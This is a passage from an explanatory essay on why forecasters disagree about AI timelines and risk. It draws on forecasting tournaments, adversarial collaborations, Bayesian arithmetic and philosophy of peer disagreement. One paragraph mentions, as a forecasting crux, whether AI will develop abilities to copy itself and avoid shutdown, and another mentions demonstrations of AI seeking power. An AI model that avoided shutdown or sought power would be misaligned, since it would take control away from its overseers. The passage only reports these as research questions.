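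Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists remained more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This is a reason to suspect bias in this group, but it does not show that the sceptics were right, since they had not changed their views much either.

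Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those concerned AI's performance in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
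| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. These four results are not fully independent, because all of them reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, for example, and the experts' median forecast for carbon capture was further off than the superforecasters'.

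The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how worried they were about AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

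### An eight-week search for cruxes

The stalemate may have persisted because participants had too little time to understand arguments about AI. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project concerned catastrophe rather than AI timelines, so participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

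Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, debated in writing and by video, and by the end could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

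The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would resolve by 2030. To measure a crux, each person estimated how likely a given answer was and what they would believe after learning it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1% and would rise to 3.37% if a particular event happened or fall to 0.41% if it did not. A question that changed a sceptic's estimate this much would be fairly informative by the project's standards.

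The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. They expected that learning the answer in 2030 would narrow that gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

No single question had a larger effect because the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned group would change its views most in response to answers about progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. The sceptics would respond more to new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability dominate public debate about timelines, but they would not change either group's views much.

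The project did find one disagreement about dates. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Yet the groups largely agreed about what AI will be able to do this century. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group.

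Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed strongly may be unusually hard to persuade. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought that both theories had become more precise. These are self-reports, but they suggest that adversarial collaborations can change minds when the opponents can run an experiment together, which they cannot do for the year 2100.

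### A joint statement without a near-term dispute

The statement by Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues grew out of a different approach. A two-day workshop in July 2025 tried to find predictions for the next few years on which the camps strongly disagreed. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini took part, and the participants were surprised that they couldn't find any.

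Both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Both also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, because a system that usually succeeds can still fail in ways no travel agent would. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side thought it was a close call. That side's median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

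Some of this common ground may already be gone. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, a related but narrower milestone, to 2027. The group had also expected that AI would not be independently discovering new science in early 2029. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, that prediction could look doubtful, depending on whether mathematics counts as science and how much help the system had.

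Where the two camps do agree, their larger dispute is harder to settle. If both expect the same benchmark scores in 2027, those scores will give neither a reason to move towards the other's view. The group recognised this problem and said it was working on measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier.

### Why shared evidence can leave a gap open

Two people who interpret new evidence in the same way can still end up further apart. Suppose one thinks there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance, which is odds of 1 to 1. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if one is coming as if none is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, each multiplies their odds by three. The first person's odds become 3 to 4, or 43%, and the second's become 3 to 1, or 75%, so the gap between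 them grows from 30 percentage points to 32.

The table shows how evidence of different strengths would change the starting points, which are close to Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for an explosion before 2029.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the event is coming | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8% | 25% | 17 |
| 1 (uninformative) | 20% | 50% | 30 |
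| 3 | 43% | 75% | 32 |
| 10 | 71% | 91% | 19 |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 3 |

The second person's odds remain four times the first person's in every row. The percentages converge only because both approach 0% or 100%. One piece of evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold outweighs four independent pieces that each shift them threefold. Independent evidence about AI is scarce because benchmark scores, time horizons and the companies' revenues all partly reflect the same few models.

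In practice, forecasters also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose METR publishes another jump in time horizons. The person at 50% considers the jump three times as likely if an explosion is coming than if one isn't, and rises to 75%. The person at 20% finds Naam's argument convincing, thinks the benchmark would have jumped either way, and stays at 20%. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 55, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. To close it, they would first have to settle whether benchmark gains carry over to real work.

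A well-known theorem seems to imply that experts will eventually agree. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people, with probability distributions P and Q, who watch the same endless series of observations, revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and agree on which events have zero probability. Blackwell and Dubins proved that each person should assign probability 1 to their predictions merging. As the number of observations n grows, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event that future observations could settle, |P(event | first n observations) − Q(event | first n observations)|, shrinks to zero.

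The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Someone who gives AGI no chance at all will never change their mind, because multiplying odds of zero by anything leaves zero. Forecasters also don't see the same evidence, since AI companies keep much of theirs private. The largest difficulty is that the theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit of unlimited observations, so it can't be used to predict how far apart two people will be in 2028.

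Before then, time may narrow their disagreement more than any argument does. Suppose both people think the risk of an explosion is constant from month to month until the end of 2028. If half the period passes without one and they learn nothing else, the 50% forecast falls to 29% and the 20% forecast to 11%. The gap narrows from 30 points to 18. At the deadline it disappears, because both will know whether the explosion happened.

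Decisive evidence could come sooner, for instance if a company's AI ran its research for months without human researchers and progress kept accelerating. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project said they would respond much more to real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. But a demonstration strong enough to move someone from 20% to 96% might come only after the explosion had begun.

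## Why divergent forecasts are normal in a hard science

In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. The field abandoned the theory over the next thirty years, during which able chemists who knew about the same experiments disagreed over whether to give it up. Philosophers of science have used this and similar cases to argue that such disagreement is normal and that a field may even need it. Their arguments are the best defence of the wide spread in AI timelines, though some apply to forecasting better than others.

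### Why careful scientists reach different conclusions

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five standards that scientists share. A good theory is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. Scientists who share these standards can still disagree. Each standard is imprecise, so they can differ about how it applies to a particular case. The standards also conflict with one another, so scientists have to decide which matters more.

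Kuhn thinks accuracy comes closest to being decisive, but it didn't settle the dispute over phlogiston. The rival oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Chemists had to judge which of these facts was more important to explain.

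Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also contradicted the accepted explanations of why stones fall and how water pumps work. Its main advantage was explaining the broad pattern of planetary motion with one circle per planet instead of Ptolemy's two, but it saved no work for astronomers who had to calculate a planet's position. Kuhn points out that the theory became accurate only because some people had adopted it for reasons other than accuracy.

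AI forecasters make the same kind of judgment when they decide how to weigh recent benchmark trends against the slower pace of past change. Two of them could agree on what both records contain and still choose different starting points.

One objection is that this makes the choice sound like a matter of taste. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, by the philosopher John Norton, criticises calling such standards "values" because the word suggests that people may choose them freely. Two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, but the arrival date of AI that meets a fixed definition is a matter of fact. Although Kuhn's argument can show that forecasters with very different dates are both reasonable, some of those dates will still turn out to be badly wrong.

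### Dividing the work between rival methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a field can benefit when researchers with the same evidence work on different theories. He imagines that the evidence gave the phlogiston theory a 51% chance of being right until 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier, who developed the rival theory, reduced it to 49%. If every chemist worked on the likelier theory, all of them would have switched as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because nobody would be working on a theory that still had almost an even chance.

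Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations indicated that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Geologists later accepted that continents move, and Kitcher thinks the field was better off because a minority had persisted.

A simplified version of his mathematical model shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem and exactly one of two methods can work. Everyone agrees that method A has a 60% chance of being the right one and method B has a 40% chance. If *n* people use the right method, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.5^*n*, which is 50% for one person, 75% for two and 97% for five. With *a* people on A and *b* people on B, the overall chance of success is 0.6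 × (1 − 0.5^*a*) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5^*b*).

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 79.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 89.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 94.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |
| 0 | 10 | 40.0% |

If all ten choose the better method, A, they succeed 60% of the time. If five work on each method, they succeed 97% of the time. The first person to move to B adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, because the tenth person on A was contributing almost nothing.

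The result depends on the first few people on a method achieving the most. Kitcher also considers methods that produce little until enough people work on them. If a method needs the whole workforce to reach its full potential, splitting the group is wasteful and everyone should join the more promising method. That could be true of some expensive work on AI timelines, such as long trials of AI in real companies, for which there are few researchers and little money.

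In the example, all ten people hold the same belief, so even the five who work on B think it is probably the wrong method. People therefore don't necessarily have to disagree for a community to get the varied effort it needs. Kitcher himself sees a difficulty, since a person who cares only about holding true beliefs has little reason to pursue an idea that is probably false unless they consider what everyone else is doing.

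Ambition can produce the same result. Suppose solving the problem earns a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all ten are using A, each has a 6% chance of winning. Someone who switched to B alone would have a 20% chance. People would keep switching until six were using A and four were using B, when nobody could gain by moving. The group would then succeed 96.6% of the time, almost the best possible, even though everyone agreed on the odds.

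AI forecasters have divided their work in this way. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast drew on several Open Philanthropy reports. One compared the computing power needed to train an AI with estimates for the human brain, and implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055. Another used little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested, and gave 13% by 2060. Karnofsky weighed these and other approaches to reach his own single forecast. The reports' estimates differed widely, but Open Philanthropy didn't need people with opposing beliefs about timelines to produce them.

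The division of labour is a good reason to want several methods of forecasting AI, because if everyone extrapolated the same benchmark, one flaw in it would mislead the whole field. It does less to justify the gap between median forecasts of 2027 and 2050, because forecasters could develop rival models and still assign similar probabilities.

In practice, the effort people put into a theory is hard to separate from their belief in it. Kitcher lists perseverance, personal investment and loyalty among the motives that keep people working on unpopular theories. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 is unlikely to spend a year modelling an intelligence explosion in 2027. Strong convictions may get the less popular models built, but they also make the published dates less reliable. Averaging varied forecasts can recover some of the lost accuracy.

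### When agreement comes too early

Shared evidence can also lead a group to settle on the wrong answer before it has learned enough. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment. The researchers already know the old treatment's effects well, and they put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works with the treatment they think is better, so only the two most optimistic test the new one.

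Suppose the new treatment is better, but both of these researchers get unlucky results, each 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse. Once all four share their results and update by Bayes' rule, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now favors it, so nobody tests it again and the group never discovers its mistake. In this example, the group would abandon a better treatment this way 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and would have run another test.

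Zollman then simulated larger groups. The simulation works as follows:

1. Each agent starts with a random probability that the new option is better. The old option succeeds 50% of the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the agents think the true figure could instead be 49.9%.
2. In each round, every agent tries the option they currently favor 1,000 times.
3. Agents see their own results and those of the agents they are connected to, and update their probabilities.
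4. The run ends when everyone has abandoned the new option or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman ran this simulation 10,000 times for each network. Agents in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, found the better option more often than agents who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can discourage the whole group at once, whereas in a ring it discourages only a few agents and the others carry on testing.

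In this model, sharing less helps scientists only under some settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found this in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by running the model with a much wider range of settings. In a group of ten, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when the groups were larger or the agents collected more data in each round. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average, while the ring always found it but needed 1,977 rounds.

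According to Rosenstock and her co-authors, less communication helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, they think it is better for researchers to keep exploring both options or for the field to demand more data before it rejects one. Both remedies still let everyone use all the evidence.

A broader claim, that a community needs a period of varied opinion before it settles, held up in every model they discussed. Zollman (2025), reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, similarly concludes that variety of opinion or behaviour helps groups with difficult problems, a consistent finding in both simulations and experiments with human subjects. It makes little difference to easy problems, which people can usually solve alone. But whatever keeps people from agreeing too early can also keep them from agreeing on a theory that works,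 as Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

AI forecasting looks like one of the difficult problems, because it has few dedicated forecasters and little independent evidence, and rival views predict similar benchmark scores for the next few years. But the mechanism in Zollman's model applies only partly. His medical researchers stop getting evidence about the new treatment because they stop testing it, and he notes that this would not happen to passive observers. Most AI forecasters are closer to observers, since METR can keep publishing time horizons whatever forecasters believe about 2027.

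Early agreement would do more harm where researchers' beliefs determine what they measure. If everyone had trusted the benchmark trends, Naam might not have compared them with OpenAI's and Google's records of real use. Researchers would have had less reason to build longer tasks for the next generation of models if everyone had dismissed the trends.

Agreement can also form on little evidence, as in what economists call an information cascade. Zollman's review describes people taking turns guessing whether a bag contains more red or blue marbles. Each person draws three marbles in private and hears only the earlier guesses. If the first three people say "red", it is rational for a fourth who draws two blue marbles and one red to say "red" as well, and people after her reason in the same way. The whole group can end up wrong even if all their marbles together would have given the right answer.

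AI forecasters could produce the same kind of empty consensus if they shifted their dates towards well-known forecasts. The risk is smaller when they publish their evidence along with their dates, as the AI Futures Project does with its models, because others can then judge the reasons.

### The comparison with climate science

Climate science has been productive for decades despite wide uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The standard estimate stayed near 1.5–4.5 °C from 1979 until 2021, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, narrowed it. The top of that range was three times the bottom, but every value in it meant substantial warming. During those four decades, scientists established that human emissions were warming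 the planet.

However, this range expressed a joint judgment about how uncertain the answer was, so it is closer to one forecaster's 80% interval than to a set of rival medians. The spread of AI timelines is different because AI forecasters have no such joint judgment.

Some climate scientists have argued that the IPCC valued agreement too highly. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) wrote that the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcomes, whose numbers then stuck in policymakers' minds. They thought that, since the basic science was well established, governments now needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. The environmental magazine Grist read their main point as being that the consensus probably understated future impacts, especially sea-level rise. Oppenheimer had been a lead author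 of several IPCC reports. IEEE Spectrum, which interviewed him about the article, explained that the panel sometimes omitted hotly debated items to get its main points across.

Much of the worry about sea level concerned the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer asked why a consensus about the ice sheet's contribution to sea-level rise, expressed in the IPCC's third assessment, disappeared before the fourth. The climate scientist Judith Curry reproduced the abstract of their study in her blog post *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012).

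Other scientists disputed the criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* that called several of the article's statements misleading. The letter objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level. Even if the letter is right about what happened inside the IPCC, a single agreed number can hide important risks. For example, a report that gave only the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median of 2050 for AGI would leave out the one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039 that the institute's experts gave under the same condition.

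Climate science gives less reason to expect that AI forecasters will come to agree in time. Climate scientists had an agreed physical theory of how greenhouse gases trap heat, and they could compare it with new measurements every year. AI forecasters have no agreed theory of what a system needs to match people, or of how much faster research would go if AI did it. They can test forecasts of benchmarks and other intermediate steps, but AGI itself will mostly be a one-off event. Karnofsky compares forecasting it to predicting who will win an election, as opposed to studying how elections work. Even election forecasters have an advantage over AGI forecasters, because they can test their methods on many past elections.

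Climate scientists also had far more time. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. AI can change faster than researchers can complete a study. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, some participants ruined the experiment by dropping out or changing what they worked on, because they didn't want to be assigned to work without AI.

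The same essay, which is about the risks of AI rather than its arrival date, concludes that the evidence will almost certainly never be as strong as it is for climate change or for tobacco and lung cancer. But it also argues that the speed of AI development helps, because every new model gives researchers something to test. Scientists may therefore still be able to agree on enough to justify serious technical standards. For timelines, new models help only if forecasters can say in advance which results would favor an early date and which a late one. The two camps behind the joint statement in Asterisk had trouble doing this.

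### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky see expert disagreement about AI as a sign that the field is immature. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, they compare the current state of AI to alchemy and argue that experts in a mature technical field would not disagree this much about how a machine works. They say practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe. In AI, the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that led to modern systems disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the risk.

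They discuss the danger of AI, but much of their argument also applies to timelines. Forecasters disagree about the future partly because they disagree about the present, for example about how well existing systems do real work. Specialists in a mature field would probably agree on that, even if they couldn't predict when the next breakthrough would come.

Disagreement about timelines is poor evidence that AGI is far away. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a field can be this confused and still be close to building it. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have been close to an atomic bomb, because building one required a detailed understanding of how it worked. AI companies, by contrast, train systems whose inner workings they don't understand, and those systems still improve every year. If this continues, a company could build AGI while experts are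 still arguing about how to recognise it.

The alchemy comparison is a fair criticism of how little the field knows, but people in a young field can reason honestly and still lack the theory or measurements that would bring them to agreement. Kuhn thought Joseph Priestley, the most famous defender of phlogiston, was unreasonable to resist the new chemistry for as long as he did. But he also thought historians would find no point at which such resistance became unscientific. This kind of disagreement differs from misconduct, such as a company manufacturing doubt to protect its sales.

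Forecasters should still be less sure of themselves in an immature field. Without a tested theory, a narrow interval around 2028 needs stronger support than it would in an established science, and so does a confident claim that nothing will happen before 2050. Evidence eventually led chemists to replace phlogiston, which offers some hope that it will settle this matter too. But that took about thirty years, and most of the current forecasts give advanced AI at least an even chance of arriving in less time.

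## What to believe when well-informed people disagree

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, then learns that a colleague who has read the same papers gives it 30%. Their field may benefit from having both of them, but she still has to decide what to believe. The colleague is her epistemic peer if he is about as well informed as she is and about as good at judging the question. Philosophers haven't agreed on what she should believe in that case. They began to study such cases in detail only in this century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018).

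### Giving a peer equal weight

On the equal-weight view, the forecaster should trust her colleague's judgment as much as her own, which would take her to about 50%. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports this view with an example in which two friends each work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely. He says much the same about two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records. If one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

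Christensen argues that the friend who got $43 can't dismiss the other answer by relying on her own calculation, because that calculation is in dispute. She needs independent grounds for deciding who made the mistake. If her friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, she would have such grounds, because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. Some AI forecasts fail a similar check by giving a future date for something that AI can already do.

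The best argument for equal weight is probably in Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). Suppose a woman believes her friend judges close horse races as well as she does, but stays 70% confident in her own verdict whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times. If she treated the races as independent, she would be more than 99.9% sure she had been right more often than her friend. She would have concluded that she was the better judge without ever finding out who won a race, which Elga considers absurd.

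Critics object that the equal-weight view would force people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question. Elga answers that people rarely have peers on such questions. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related matters, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion. If Ann set all these matters aside, she would have too little information left to judge Beth's reliability.

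Disagreements about AI timelines are tied to other disagreements in the same way. A forecaster who trusts benchmark trends and expects AI to speed up its own development may think a colleague who doubts both is a poor judge of dates. Elga's answer keeps the equal-weight view from being absurd, but it also means the view gives little guidance in the deepest disputes.

The view can also undermine itself, because someone who gives equal weight to philosophers who reject it should become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this makes the advice incoherent. He proposes compromising on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

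### Counting the original evidence

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal-weight view ignores what the evidence supports. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one of whom gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%. The evidence supports 20%. The equal-weight view would move both to 50%, even though the second person had judged the evidence correctly.

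Splitting the difference can also make two people's mistakes seem reasonable to them. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other says 90%. If they compromise on 80%, they will consider it reasonable, though neither had a good reason for such a high number.

Kelly instead defends the total-evidence view, which holds that the right belief depends on both the original evidence and how peers judged it. Peers' opinions matter because nobody can be certain of having reasoned well. Kelly describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof, shows it to her colleagues one at a time and hears from each that it is wrong. Although the proof is valid, she should become less confident in it. If enough people judge the evidence independently, their opinions can outweigh it.

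Whether people formed their opinions independently matters more than how many people hold them. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction about language that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Many of them had probably taken the view from their teachers, so a hundred of their opinions were much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. AI forecasters also learn from one another and read the same METR charts, so ten similar forecasts may be worth only two or three independent ones.

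The main difficulty with the total-evidence view is applying it. The forecaster at 70% and her colleague at 30% each believe they have read the evidence correctly, so each could cite Kelly as a reason to move less than halfway. Kelly's partial answer is that peers can examine each other's reasoning, as if they could open two thermometers that disagree and see which one is faulty. That works well for a proof or an explicit forecasting model, but less well for a judgment about how closely AI resembles electricity.

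### Whether both can be right to disagree

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* quotes the philosopher Gideon Rosen, who considers this obvious. Jurors can split over a difficult case, and palaeontologists can disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable. Kuhn's account of how scientists weigh simplicity against accuracy makes the idea more plausible, since there may be no single correct weighting.

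Christensen tests permissivism with two doctors who have examined the same patient. One diagnosis is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctors weigh these virtues differently, so one gives the simpler diagnosis a 65% probability and the other 35%. Suppose the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be strange for the first doctor to order it while admitting that her colleague's opinion had just as much support. If his way of weighing evidence is usually as accurate as hers, she has no reason to think she is the one who is right this time. If it is usually less accurate, she shouldn't call it equally reasonable.

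Permissivism is most convincing for small differences. Kelly, who is sympathetic to it, uses the example of one person who is 70% confident and another who is slightly less confident. A standard would have to be much more permissive to count both a median of 2027 and a median of 2050 as reasonable. Even then, the forecaster would learn only that nobody could criticise her for staying at 70%, not whether 70% was too high.

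The table shows what each view implies for her, assuming that she and her colleague share a substantial body of evidence.

| View | If the evidence supports 70% | If the evidence supports 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Move to 50% | Move to 50% |
| Total evidence | Settle between 50% and 70% | Settle between 30% and 50% |
| Permissivism | May stay at 70% | May stay at 70% only if that is also a reasonable reading |

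### Aumann's theorem

On all three views, reasonable people may at least start out disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that under certain conditions their disagreement cannot last. Suppose two people start with the same probability distribution P, called a common prior, and then receive different private information, I₁ and I₂. Their probabilities for an event A become q₁ = P(A | I₁) and q₂ = P(A | I₂). If q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, then q₁ = q₂. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

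Two forecasters can combine their evidence without showing it to each other. Suppose Carla and David both start at 50% for AGI by 2035. Carla sees evidence that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, which takes her to 80%. David sees independent evidence that is only half as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't, which takes him to 33%. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both then multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 4 and by ½, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%. This is higher than the midpoint of their estimates, 57%, because Carla's evidence was stronger.

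AI forecasters don't have a common prior, since they start from different base rates. Their opinions aren't common knowledge either. Carla can't tell from a published median whether David has heard her latest number and taken it into account. She would also have to trust him to update correctly and report honestly, which is a lot to assume about someone raising money for an AI company.

Private evidence alone, however, does not explain lasting disagreement. If everyone trusted an insider's honesty and judgment, the insider could share a probability without revealing company secrets, and outsiders could learn from it.

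In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson draw on results like Aumann's to argue that people who cared only about the truth would rarely keep disagreeing once they knew each other's opinions. A person's starting assumptions come partly from accidents of temperament and upbringing, and few people have good evidence that these accidents brought them closer to the truth than everyone else. Cowen and Hanson infer that most people who keep disagreeing overrate their own reasoning, often without noticing.

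A permissivist would deny that different starting assumptions imply that someone is overconfident. The inference also doesn't show who is overconfident, and one person might really be the better judge. Overconfidence could explain why neither side moved much after months of discussion in the persuasion tournament, but so could each side finding the other's arguments weak. A forecaster can still take the inference as a reason to ask what evidence, apart from her own conclusion, shows that she is a better forecaster than the people she disagrees with.

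### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Forethought's essay by Ord applies this kind of reasoning to AI. His argument has four steps:

1. Very capable and well-informed people have studied AI timelines, and they still disagree.
2. Many of them are one's epistemic peers, and peers see things more clearly than oneself about half the time.
3. A narrow forecast gives very little chance to the dates that some of these peers consider likely.
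4. One should therefore spread one's probability over a wide range of years.

Ord adds that the experts come from different fields and that nobody can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Most of them are also very uncertain. The research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Disagreement among well-informed forecasters supports a wide distribution rather than a compromise date. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and a peer is certain that it will arrive between 2045 and 2060. The midpoint of their central dates is about 2041, a year that both rule out. If each has an even chance of being right, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance of arriving after 2044.

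The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is also the hardest to establish. Christensen's weather forecasters had long records showing they were equally good, but nobody has a record of predicting AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight things that affect how likely a person is to be right, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Two experts on AI will seldom match on all eight. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* goes further and argues that nobody can judge impartially who counts as a peer.

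The word "peer" also has two meanings here. It can mean someone who is as likely as you to be right about a question, or someone who is as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagree. In the encyclopedia's example, a man thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to be right about whether global warming is happening. But he is so confident it is happening that if she denied it, he would be 95% sure she was wrong. Taylor is his peer in the first sense but not the second. Ord's "half the time" requires peers in the second sense, and a forecaster who is very confident in a short timeline may deny that she has any peers of that kind.

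Ord's conclusion still holds if the rival has much less than an even chance of being the better guide. Suppose the forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives after 2040, a rival gives 90%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is the better guide. Her blended probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%, or 22%, so her 80% interval, which used to end before 2040, now extends beyond it. To keep the narrow interval, she would have to put the rival's chance of being the better guide below about 6%, which is hard to justify without a track record.

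Both sides of a disagreement can also be wrong. The encyclopedia describes two students who often get different answers to maths problems. When they differ, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong 20% of the time. Forecasters should likewise leave some probability for dates that none of them favors.

### What a blended forecast hides

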